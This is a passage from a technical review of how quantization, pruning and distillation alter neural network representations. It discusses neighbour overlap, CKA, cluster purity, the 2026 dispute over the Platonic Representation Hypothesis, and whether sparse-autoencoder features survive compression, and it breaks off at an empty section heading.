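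Using one step size for a whole layer probably exaggerates the damage. If the largest activation in a layer is 75 and almost all the others are below 5 in absolute value, the step at 4 bits is 150/15, or 10, so rounding turns all those smaller values into zero. At 8 bits, the step is about 0.6 and most of them stay distinct. Von Strauss notes that clipping extreme values or giving each coordinate its own scale could reduce the distortion. Practical 4-bit formats also use much finer scales, such as one for every 16 values in the NVFP4 format used in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

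Collisions are also an insensitive test for lost neighbours. An input's nearest neighbours can change long before rounding makes any two vectors identical, so the absence of collisions at 8 bits doesn't show that the neighbour lists survived. A smaller margin doesn't show that the lists changed either, because all the distances could have shrunk together. The original and rounded vectors from this experiment would be enough to compute the overlap between the neighbour lists directly, without running the model again.

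### Clusters in quantized image networks

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, looked for changes in clusters instead of individual neighbours. Their main test used a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They rounded the weights of its linear layers to 8 bits and compared its activations on 200 test images, 20 from each class, before and after rounding.

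Athreya and Rosen link every pair of images whose cosine distance is below a threshold. Images connected through a chain of links form a cluster, and raising the threshold merges clusters until only one remains. They score the clusters by purity and homogeneity. Purity is the share of images whose own class is the most common one in their cluster. Homogeneity is the share of images that are in the cluster containing the most images of their class. If 16 of a class's 20 images form one cluster and the other 4 are each on their own, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.8. They chose the threshold that gave the best weighted average of the two scores, so the method needs labels, unlike neighbour overlap.

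| | Original | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Homogeneity, layer 9 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Homogeneity, layer 10 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Homogeneity, layer 11 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The early layers hardly changed, but they had little class structure to lose. At layer 11, the final one, the drop of 0.05 means about 10 of the 200 images left their class's main group. Purity stayed at 0.98 there, so the classes split into separate groups but did not mix with one another.

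Athreya and Rosen conclude that accuracy isn't enough to judge the quality of compression, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The scores are averages over three samples of 200 images. In a separate analysis of the same uncompressed network, also averaged over three samples, homogeneity was 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. The two measurements of the uncompressed network differ by 0.06 and 0.02, roughly half the apparent effect of quantization. The fall in accuracy also wasn't negligible, since the error rate rose by half, from 4% to 6%.

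In their experiments with damaged images, mild motion blur reduced the uncompressed network's accuracy to 93.8%, about the same as after quantization. Its layer-11 homogeneity fell from 0.87 to 0.84, a slightly smaller drop than quantization caused. The method of choosing the threshold differed a little, but the comparison suggests that the clusters changed about as much as one would expect from the loss of accuracy.

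A second network, ResNet-50, is a better example of a change that didn't show up in accuracy. Its accuracy was 89.5% both before and after 8-bit rounding, but diagrams of its clusters showed classes merging and splitting differently. This comparison is visual and doesn't measure the size of the change.

Clusters built from chains of links can also exaggerate or hide changes in neighbours. If a single link joins two groups of ten images, lengthening it slightly can split the cluster in half while almost every image keeps its nearest neighbours. Conversely, all the images in a cluster can change neighbours without lowering homogeneity, as long as a chain still connects them. Athreya and Rosen attribute the broken clusters to disrupted local neighbourhoods, but they didn't test this by measuring neighbour overlap.

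### A score that predicts lost accuracy

Shinde and Sharma (2026), in *Do Coresets, Pruning, and Quantization Preserve Neural Network Representations?*, combined four properties of a representation into one score, called REPS. The first is effective rank, roughly the number of directions across which the activations vary. The second is the extent to which neurons remain active, since compression can permanently silence some of them. The other two are how well the classes separate and how closely the spread of variance across directions matches the original network's.

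They tested REPS on ResNet-18, an image network, using the same ten-class photo dataset as Athreya and Rosen. REPS had a correlation of 0.988 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.141 for weight similarity. REPS also did better than prediction agreement. Besides pruned and quantized networks, the study covered coreset selection, which trains a network on a small, carefully chosen part of the data. Coreset selection changes the training set instead of compressing a finished network, so differences in what the network learned can contribute to the result.

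The poor performance of weight similarity fits Chen and colleagues' comparison of trained and random models, in which equally small changes to the weights led to very different errors in the activations. Activations are therefore better than weights for predicting the effect of compression.

REPS is supposed to find changes that accuracy misses, so a correlation close to 1 with accuracy is only partly a point in its favour. If REPS always followed accuracy, an analyst with labelled test data could simply measure accuracy. REPS would be most useful where labels are scarce, but one of its components, class separation, requires data divided into classes. Prediction agreement may correlate less well with lost accuracy because it also counts answers that changed without affecting overall accuracy. REPS also summarises a representation as a whole, so two networks could match on all four properties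 even if many individual images had different neighbours.

### Repairing 4-bit models with CKA

Training might restore representations that compression has changed. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Output Matching* with two language models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They started from a common repair method in which the original model is the teacher and its 4-bit version is the student. Training reduces the difference between their output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. This encourages the student to give the same outputs but leaves it free to change how it computes them.

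Tu and colleagues added a second penalty, for low CKA between matching blocks. At every training step, they rescaled it to the same size as the output penalty so that neither dominated. For Qwen, the CKA penalty made each step 0.5% slower and increased memory use by 7%. They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME25), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-D) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

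| Version | AIME25 | GPQA-D | LiveCodeBench | Average CKA | Last-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, original | 89.1 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit, no training | 85.0 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| 4-bit, trained on outputs | 87.9 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 0.958 | 0.740 |
| 4-bit, trained on outputs and CKA | 88.3 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| Qwen, original | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
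| 4-bit, no training | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4-bit, trained on outputs | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 4-bit, trained on outputs and CKA | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Quantization lowered Qwen's score on the mathematics test by 16.7 points, while its average CKA stayed at 1.00 to two decimal places. Training on outputs alone then lowered CKA in both models but raised five of the six scores and left the sixth unchanged. CKA is therefore a poor guide to which of these 4-bit models works best.

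One possible reason is that CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions, where rounding may do much of its damage. Another is that these tests require long written solutions. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small change at one step can alter the rest of the solution. Chen and colleagues analysed only individual predictions, so their finding that outputs change little may not hold for long solutions.

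Adding the CKA penalty still seems to have helped. Compared with training on outputs alone, it raised five of the six scores and left the other unchanged. The gains for Nemotron were small, at 0.4 points on mathematics and 1.4 on programming, while those for Qwen ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 points. Tu and colleagues argue that the penalty prevents the student from learning shortcuts that distort its internal geometry, which output training alone allows. But the penalty may also have helped simply by limiting how far training moved the student from its starting point. Comparing it with a penalty that limits movement without using CKA would help separate these explanations.

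Neighbour overlap would be particularly informative for the Nemotron model trained only on outputs. That model has a last-layer CKA of 0.740, and neighbour overlap would help to show whether this reflects a general rearrangement of the inputs or just the movement of a few outliers or one large group.

### Pruned networks

In 2020, researchers compared the layers of pruned and unpruned image networks. They used iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly removes the smallest weights and retrains the network. Measured with SVCCA, a similarity measure, the first convolutional layers and the final fully connected layers stayed similar to their unpruned counterparts, while the layers in between became much less similar. The pruned networks therefore seemed to reach similar final representations through different intermediate ones. In a follow-up with more networks, datasets and similarity measures,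 the results depended heavily on the measure.

That dependence makes the dip in the middle layers hard to interpret. SVCCA did poorly in Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers, so a low SVCCA score after pruning could come from differences in directions that matter little to the network.

Retraining complicates the comparison further. In one experiment, researchers pruned VGG16, an image network with 93.6% accuracy, until it needed half the original computation. Several methods kept accuracy between 93.2% and 93.6%, but those that relied on extensive retraining, including magnitude pruning and random channel removal, did not preserve the original network's boundaries between classes. The retraining had in effect produced a new network with about the same accuracy. To find out how much the pruning itself changed, an analyst would need to measure the nearest-neighbour overlap before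 and after retraining.

There is less evidence about representations in pruned language models. Deleting weights disturbs the input to later blocks, so trained blocks may correct part of the damage, as they do with rounding errors, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, to compare pruning with rounding. When the two methods gave about the same perplexity, they damaged largely the same features, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.86 in Pythia-70M and 0.79 in Gemma-2-2B.

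That comparison used mild compression, either 6-bit rounding or the removal of 16% to 18% of the weights. At 50% sparsity, the two methods might do quite different damage. But if neighbours follow the same pattern as features, a lightly pruned model and a lightly quantized one with equal perplexity should lose many of the same neighbours. Measuring neighbour overlap between the two compressed models, and between each of them and the original, would test this.

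## Comparing a large model with a smaller one

Quantized and pruned models begin with the original's weights, so an analyst can attribute most of their lost neighbours to compression. A distilled student or a smaller member of a model family usually begins with its own random weights. Low neighbour overlap with the large model can therefore come from the smaller model's lower capacity, different training data or different random start.

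### The same-size control

To find out how much the random start matters, the analyst can compare two models of the same size that learned from the same data but used different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. Here is an invented set of results:

| Comparison | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two large models | Seed | 0.70 |
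| Two small models | Seed | 0.60 |
| Two small models, different data | Seed and data | 0.57 |
| Large and small, same data | Seed and size | 0.50 |

Two large models share only about 70% of their neighbours, and two small ones about 60%. If small models were just more variable versions of large ones, the overlap between the sizes should therefore be roughly 0.65. The measured overlap is 0.50, so size accounts for only about 0.15 of the missing 0.50. Most of the rest comes from the seed, and the different data reduced the overlap by just 0.03.

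Without two models of the same size trained from different seeds, an analyst cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. For example, Lin and Smith found an overlap of 0.42 between a small and a large ELMo, but this does not show how much of the difference came from size. Few developers train a large model twice, so the analyst may have seed pairs only for the smaller sizes.

Random starting weights can change neighbours even when two models compute the same outputs, because one layer can stretch the representation along an axis and the next can undo the stretch. Shi and colleagues tested this in linear autoencoders, simple networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours within the chosen tolerance, however many training examples they had. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs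 agreed reliably once each run had at least 4,096 examples. In more realistic image networks trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed even without weight decay, contrary to the prediction. The size of the effect of random starting weights is therefore hard to predict, so it is safer to measure it.

Shi and colleagues also compared four pairs of Pythia-410M language models trained from different seeds, using k = 10 and sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. The overlap hardly changed as the set grew. At the median rates they report, using 64 times as many inputs would leave a seed pair with about 96% of its overlap, but a pair of different image models with only about 42%. This suggests another check on a small model. If its overlap with the large model falls as the probe set grows and the seed pair's does not, the large and small models differ in fine distinctions by more than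 a change of seed would explain.

High overlap between models trained from different seeds doesn't prove that they learned the same thing. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports that two untrained image networks with the same architecture and different random weights share 72% to 89% of their neighbours, while untrained networks with different architectures share about 54%. For language models, the figures are 40% to 80% with the same architecture and about 35% with different ones. Random layers probably preserve much of the similarity in the pixels or words, and networks with the same architecture do so in similar ways. Trained and untrained networks share far fewer neighbours, so training does change which items are neighbours. The overlap between an untrained large model and an untrained small one is therefore a useful extra baseline. If it is as high as the trained pair's overlap,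 the trained pair's overlap is weak evidence that the small model learned what the large one did.

### What distilled students inherit

*Neural Network Compression* (Mason-Williams, 2024) compared the outputs of compressed networks with those of their originals. Pruned and quantized networks stayed close to the original, but distilled students differed from their teachers about as much as independently trained networks differ from one another. Mason-Williams concluded that distillation is a form of regularisation, which improves training by discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely, rather than true compression. A follow-up, *Knowledge Distillation* (Mason-Williams et al., 2024), found significant similarity between students and teachers in two of three architectures, though less than expected.

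*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) then trained more than 4,000 networks with stricter controls. It compared each student with a network of the same size that had no teacher, and with one whose "teacher" gave every possible answer the same probability. If the student agrees with the real teacher more than both controls do, the extra agreement probably comes from what the teacher learned. The table gives prediction disagreement with the teacher. The student column uses the setting that relies most on the teacher, and the last column uses the best of three settings.

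| Teacher, student and data | Distilled student | No teacher | Uninformative teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 49.7% | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18, ImageNet | 23.5% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Nano-GPT, Pico-GPT, Shakespeare | 21.4% | 25.2% | 25.2% |

On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the teacher made almost no difference. Its accuracy on the training images was 99.98%, so its outputs on them gave the student little information beyond the labels. In a related experiment with a teacher and student of the same size, the researchers randomly altered the training images, which lowered the teacher's training accuracy to 84%. The student then disagreed with the teacher on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for a network trained without a teacher. Without the alterations, the figures were 15.1% and 15.3%.

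With the altered images, distillation also raised students' agreement with the teacher's wrong answers by about 12 percentage points, far more than it raised agreement with the right ones. Some difference is expected, because an accurate network already gives most of the teacher's correct answers and has little room to agree more. An analyst who finds that a student agrees more with its teacher should still check whether the extra agreement is on right or wrong answers.

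These experiments measured outputs, and a student can match its teacher's outputs without keeping the same nearest neighbours. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that the usual training objective, a small KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, does little to keep the representations similar. Suppose the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the student gives them 0.99, 0.00999 and 0.00001. The KL divergence is only about 0.00014, because unlikely answers contribute little to it. But the student's probability for the last answer is a tenth of the teacher's, which is a difference of 2.3 between the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. In a language model, these scores are dot products with the final representation, so comparing logits can reveal a difference in representations that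 barely shows in the probabilities. The paper therefore recommends training students to match logits. The same weakness may help explain why Tu and colleagues' 4-bit Nemotron model had a last-layer CKA of only 0.740 after training on outputs alone.

Other methods train the student on the teacher's internal layers. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distinguishes methods that match the vectors at chosen layers from those that match relations between examples, such as distances. Matching relations works even when the student's layers are narrower than the teacher's.

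*What Do Students Learn?* (2026) reports that distilled image networks suppress low-frequency features more than ordinary small networks do, and rely on fewer features to classify images. If few inputs have the suppressed features, those inputs could lose many of their neighbours while the average overlap stays high. A distilled student could then have a higher average overlap than an undistilled small model but still be worse for unusual inputs.

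### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Most of the evidence on how neighbours change with model size comes from a debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which has little to do with compression. Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, they converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are different shadows of the same world.

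"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests the idea that more capable models represent data more similarly. It compares 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours two models share. The models were grouped by how many of 19 classification tasks they could solve. The most capable models shared many neighbours with one another, while weak models had more varied representations. This seems to suggest that a small, weak model should share few neighbours with a large one, or even with another small one.

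However, the models differed in training data as well as ability. Forty-nine of the 78 were ResNet-18 networks that differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. Another 11 were ResNet-50 networks trained on various real and synthetic collections. Unusual training data could make a network both weak and different from the others, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size.

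Huh and colleagues also compared language models with image models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the image models. The highest overlap was 0.16, about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

One explanation Huh and colleagues give is the capacity hypothesis. If there is a best way to represent the data, large models are more likely to find it, while small ones may settle on different approximations. Two large models trained from different seeds should then share more neighbours than two small ones do. The same-size control can test this. Huh and colleagues also expect a model with limited capacity to match a better one only up to some limit, and note that models built for a single purpose may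 not converge at all. For example, a small student trained only to sort support emails may share few neighbours with its teacher and still sort them well.

### Neighbours, distances and the dispute of 2026

In 2026, three groups reanalysed the comparison between language and image models and disagreed about which kinds of similarity grow with model size. Their results are only indirect evidence about how similar small and large language models are to each other, because they compared each language model only with image models. Two language models could each share a tenth of their neighbours with an image model and share either many or few with each other.

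Gröger and colleagues measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' ability, before and after null calibration. Calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Even among close inputs, the models agreed on the neighbours but not on the distances to them.

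They also paired the language models with video models of four sizes. Overlap rose with the size of the language model only when the video model was one of the two largest. The weaker model in a pair apparently limited the overlap. A small language model might therefore overlap about equally with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one, even if the two large models differ considerably from each other.

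*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and does not depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. The paper therefore adds a global measure that does not depend on exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this score also generally rose with model size. Across 204 pairs of models, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

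You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. After rescaling the distances in each model, they gave a link with lengths a and b the weight

exp(−|ln(a/b)| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other gets a weight of 0.39. This setting cut the average neighbour score to 39.2% of its original value and the average tree score to 34.9%. A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, but it also flattened their rise with model size. You and colleagues conclude that the important distinction is between relations and distances, more than between local and global structure.

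Shi and colleagues reply that tree overlap mostly measures neighbour overlap. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise adding that link and removing a longer one would shorten the tree. In the earlier six-point example, the tree links A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–F, and only C–D joins points that are not nearest neighbours. Compression leaves this tree unchanged, although the overlap at k = 1 is only 0.67. In the real models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. Nearly all pairs had more of the other shared links than chance would predict, but there was no clear evidence that these links increased with model size. Tree overlap is therefore weak evidence that larger models agree more on global structure.

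Shi and colleagues also question whether the CKA trend really disappears after calibration. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest CKA over all pairs of layers, and the chance threshold for this maximum can grow faster with model size than the score does. For example, the highest CKA might rise from 0.50 for a small model to 0.55 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The calibrated score would then fall from (0.50 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.38, to (0.55 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or 0.31, so the large model would look less similar despite its higher original score.

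The next table shows the average rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained. In the other three families, the threshold rose at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. Calibration also had little effect on the trends in neighbour overlap and debiased CKA, changing them by at most 0.06.

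This is a good argument against relying on a calibrated maximum of CKA, but the evidence about size is weaker. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Preparing the vectors differently can also reverse the result for neighbour overlap. For BLOOMZ at mid depth, overlap rose with size (a correlation of 0.84) when Shi and colleagues capped unusually large activations, as Huh and colleagues had done, but fell with size (−0.92) when they scaled the vectors to unit length without a cap.

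It is therefore better to compare small models with a large one using neighbour overlap or debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance, both with and without the cap. If the cap changes the ranking of the small models, the overlaps alone don't show which one is closest to the large model.

Suppose a search system treats two documents as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.9. If a small model replaces the large one, 0.9 may be the wrong cut-off, even if the small model keeps most of the neighbours. A formula for converting one model's distances into the other's may not help much. For their image and language models, Shi and colleagues found that the best curve that kept distances in order explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did. The cut-off has to be set again using the small model's own output.

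### What a linear map can recover

Low overlap can also mean that a small model has the same information as a large one but gives some directions more weight. Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility using astronomical images in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*. Two sky surveys photographed the same 16,384 objects with different resolution, depth and colour filters. For each of 16 models from five families, Hoy and colleagues compared each object's neighbours in one survey's images with its neighbours in the other's.

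They then fitted a linear map that predicted each object's vector in the second survey from its vector in the first. They used 13,107 objects to fit the map and the remaining 3,277 to test it, since a map with millions of weights could otherwise appear to recover neighbours by fitting noise. On the test objects, the average overlap at k = 10 rose from 0.022 before the mapping to 0.042 after it, which is still fewer than one neighbour in twenty. The chance level was 0.003.

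The gain in overlap from mapping was larger for bigger models in all five families. On average, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the mapped overlap by 0.007 more than it raised the original overlap. This effect remained when Hoy and colleagues reduced every representation to 256 dimensions, so the wider layers of larger models do not fully explain it. The effect was weaker when they mapped in the opposite direction, from the second survey to the first. Rotating or uniformly scaling the vectors cannot change cosine neighbours, so the gain must have come mainly from stretching some directions more than others. In a typical model, about 5% of the map's directions accounted for 90% of the gain.

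This experiment compared two sets of images within each model, but an analyst can use the same method to compare two models. The analyst fits a linear map from the small model's vectors to the large model's on one set of inputs, then measures neighbour overlap on another set before and after mapping. If the overlap rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the small model probably has much of the information behind the large model's neighbours but scales it differently. If it stays near 0.4, the information may be missing or in a form that a linear map can't recover. Repeating the procedure on two models of the same size, trained from different seeds, shows how much of the gain would occur without a difference in size.

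The overlap before mapping matters most for searching directly with the small model's vectors. The overlap after mapping is more relevant for training a new classifier on those vectors, because the classifier can learn its own weights for each direction.

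## Whether interpretable features survive compression

Neighbour overlap shows how far compression has rearranged the inputs, but not which properties of the inputs the model has stopped representing. To study that, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Each v is a fixed direction, each z is the activity of one feature on this input, and b is a constant vector. People can often label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. Developers can then monitor a model by watching certain features, or steer it by changing them. They usually find the features in the original model but often deploy a compressed one.

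### Two ways to compare features

One method trains a new SAE on each model and compares the feature directions the two SAEs learn. A feature of the original model survives if its direction and some direction in the compressed model's SAE are each other's nearest neighbour, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This is the mutual matching that Lu and colleagues describe, applied to features instead of inputs. Requiring a mutual match prevents two original features from being matched to the same feature in the compressed model.

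Because the method compares coordinates directly, it could make every feature appear lost in a model whose representations had only been rotated. It also mixes the effect of compression with the variation between any two SAE training runs.

The other method applies the original model's SAE to both models. The analyst runs the same text through each and correlates every feature's activity in one with its activity in the other, token by token. Nothing is retrained, so any difference comes from the compressed weights. But a fixed SAE can't reveal features that are new in the compressed model, and correlation doesn't detect a uniform loss of strength. A feature whose activity halves on every token still has a correlation of 1.

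### Features in pruned models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, used the matching method on three small language models, removing up to 60% of their weights. They compared magnitude pruning with Wanda, which multiplies each weight's absolute value by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Wanda can therefore keep a small weight if its input is usually large.

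| Model and sparsity | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 73% | 84% | 94 | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52% | 67% | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% | 1% | 17% | over 1,000,000 | 110,751 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21% | 79% | 2,359 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51% | 71% | 2,583 | 53 |

Before pruning, the perplexities were 64, 410 and 18 respectively. Wanda preserved more features in every row. Borobia and colleagues write that it also did better on perplexity throughout, but their figures for Gemma 3 show that it did worse at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. For those models, which pruning method did less harm depends on whether harm is measured by feature survival or perplexity.

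Rarely active features survived much better than common ones. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the least active fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most active fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on weights that many computations share, so pruning is more likely to disturb them.

They also tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model's output. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out one feature at a time, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The 100 best-matched features and the 100 worst-matched had almost the same effect, differing by at most 1.2%.

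This result is weaker than it looks. The SAE for the unpruned Gemma 3 left 37% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so inserting its reconstruction would change the output even with every feature included. If the measured change includes this reconstruction error, as the description of the method suggests, the error could easily be much larger than the effect of a single feature. Subtracting the change caused by the full reconstruction would give a fairer test.

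### The problem of the shared seed

Borobia and colleagues also trained several SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, and only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched. Yet 79% matched between an SAE trained on the original Gemma 2 and one trained on a pruned copy. A higher match rate between two different models would be strange if match rates reflected only how similar the models are.

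Survival rates were 18 to 29 times higher than the match between seeds, probably because the comparisons between original and pruned models used seed 0 for both SAEs, which therefore started from the same random directions. Borobia and colleagues argue that this gap confirms that they measured real effects of pruning. But the match between seeds is more like an upper limit for SAEs with unrelated starting points than a minimum that any real effect should exceed.

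Using a shared seed can be reasonable. Many sets of features can describe the same activations about equally well, and two SAEs that start from the same seed may learn the same set, so the remaining differences would come mostly from pruning. In that case, the comparison between Wanda and magnitude pruning is still informative, since both had the same advantage, but 79% is not an absolute estimate of how many features survive.

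The more worrying possibility is that some features match because training did not move them far from their starting points in either SAE. The SAEs in this study update a feature mainly when it is active, so rare features get the fewest updates and would be the most likely to stay near their starting points. This could explain the high survival of rare features regardless of what the model represents. The results for Llama 3.2 add to the suspicion, because 77% of its rarest features still counted as survivors after magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity raised its perplexity to about 146 times the original.

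There is similar evidence from other SAEs, where rarer features were less stable across training seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 from different seeds and checked how often each feature reappeared. Features that reappeared in nearly every run were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, while those that almost never reappeared were active on only 0.18%.

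On average, a feature in that study reappeared about 75% of the time, at the same cosine threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that 30% of features were shared between seeds in a much larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Both figures are far above 4%, but the studies used different models, SAE sizes and amounts of training data. Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens, while Borobia and colleagues made many passes over 1.5 million. Longer training made features more reproducible in the GPT-2 study, although about 8% remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

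To help determine how much of the 79% match rate comes from the shared seed, the analyst could match the original model's SAE from seed 0 with the pruned model's SAE from seed 1, then compare that match rate with the rate between two seeds on the original model. If both rates are about 3%, the shared seed accounts for most of the 79%. Training a seed-0 SAE on an unrelated model of the same width would show how many matches the shared starting point can produce alone.

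A missing match doesn't prove that information was lost, either. One SAE might describe a three-dimensional region with three perpendicular features, while another describes the same region with the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No new direction has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with an old one, so none of the features match, yet the two sets can express exactly the same vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in real SAEs differed from run to run but lay in largely the same subspace.

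### Features in quantized models

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Evan Duan avoided the seed problem by using a fixed SAE. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation between its activity in the quantized model and in the original was above 0.9, as degraded if the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged if it was below 0.5. Duan included only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens. The results for Gemma-2-2B were as follows.

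| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of the features degraded. An engineer who looked only at perplexity would have preferred this version to the original. (Counting neurons that are almost never active would not have raised an alarm either, since Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that their number hardly changes at 8 or 4 bits.)

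The improvement deserves some caution, because the original model's perplexity was 458. Perplexity fell to 46 when Duan gave the model more preceding text, but that is still high. Borobia and colleagues measured 18 for Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, on the same collection of Wikipedia articles, though perplexities from models with different vocabularies are only roughly comparable. With the longer context, rounding to 7 bits still improved perplexity, and so did rounding to 6 bits. But a model that predicts text this badly may not respond to rounding as it would in normal use.

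The survival rates also depend on the cutoff for counting a feature as surviving. In Pythia-70M, the other model in the study, 80% of features survived 6-bit rounding with a cutoff of 0.8, 62% with 0.9, and 44% with 0.95. Depth mattered even more. At layer 2, 99.95% of features survived 6 bits, compared with the 62% at layer 4, so a single survival rate for the whole model would hide the difference between layers.

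Weakly active features were the least likely to survive. Duan divided Gemma's features into quarters by their highest activity in the original model. At 6 bits, 5% of the weakest quarter survived, compared with 92% of the strongest. This makes sense if rounding adds similar noise to every feature, because the noise would obscure weak signals first.

Frequently active features again did worse than rare ones. No SAE was retrained here, so a shared starting point cannot explain the difference. The advantage of rare features under pruning may therefore be partly real, even if the shared seed exaggerated it.

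### Simple rounding and production methods

Duan used a single scale for each row of a weight matrix. This is cruder than most production formats, which use a separate scale for each small group of weights. More elaborate methods also take the model's activations into account when rounding. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors, and AWQ reduces the rounding error in weights that multiply large activations.

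Using a separate scale for each group of weights can reduce rounding error about as much as adding one bit. Duan's rounding changed Gemma's weights by an average of 21% at 4 bits and 10% at 5 bits. With separate scales, 4-bit rounding changed a Qwen model's weights by about 11% in Varshney (2026), *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. If equal weight errors did equal damage, a typical 4-bit model would resemble the 5-bit row of the table, with 28% of features surviving instead of 12%. This is only a rough guide, because the models differ and the same amount of weight error can do very different amounts of damage. Repeating Duan's measurement with production formats would show directly how many features survive in them.

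### How reconstruction can hide changed features

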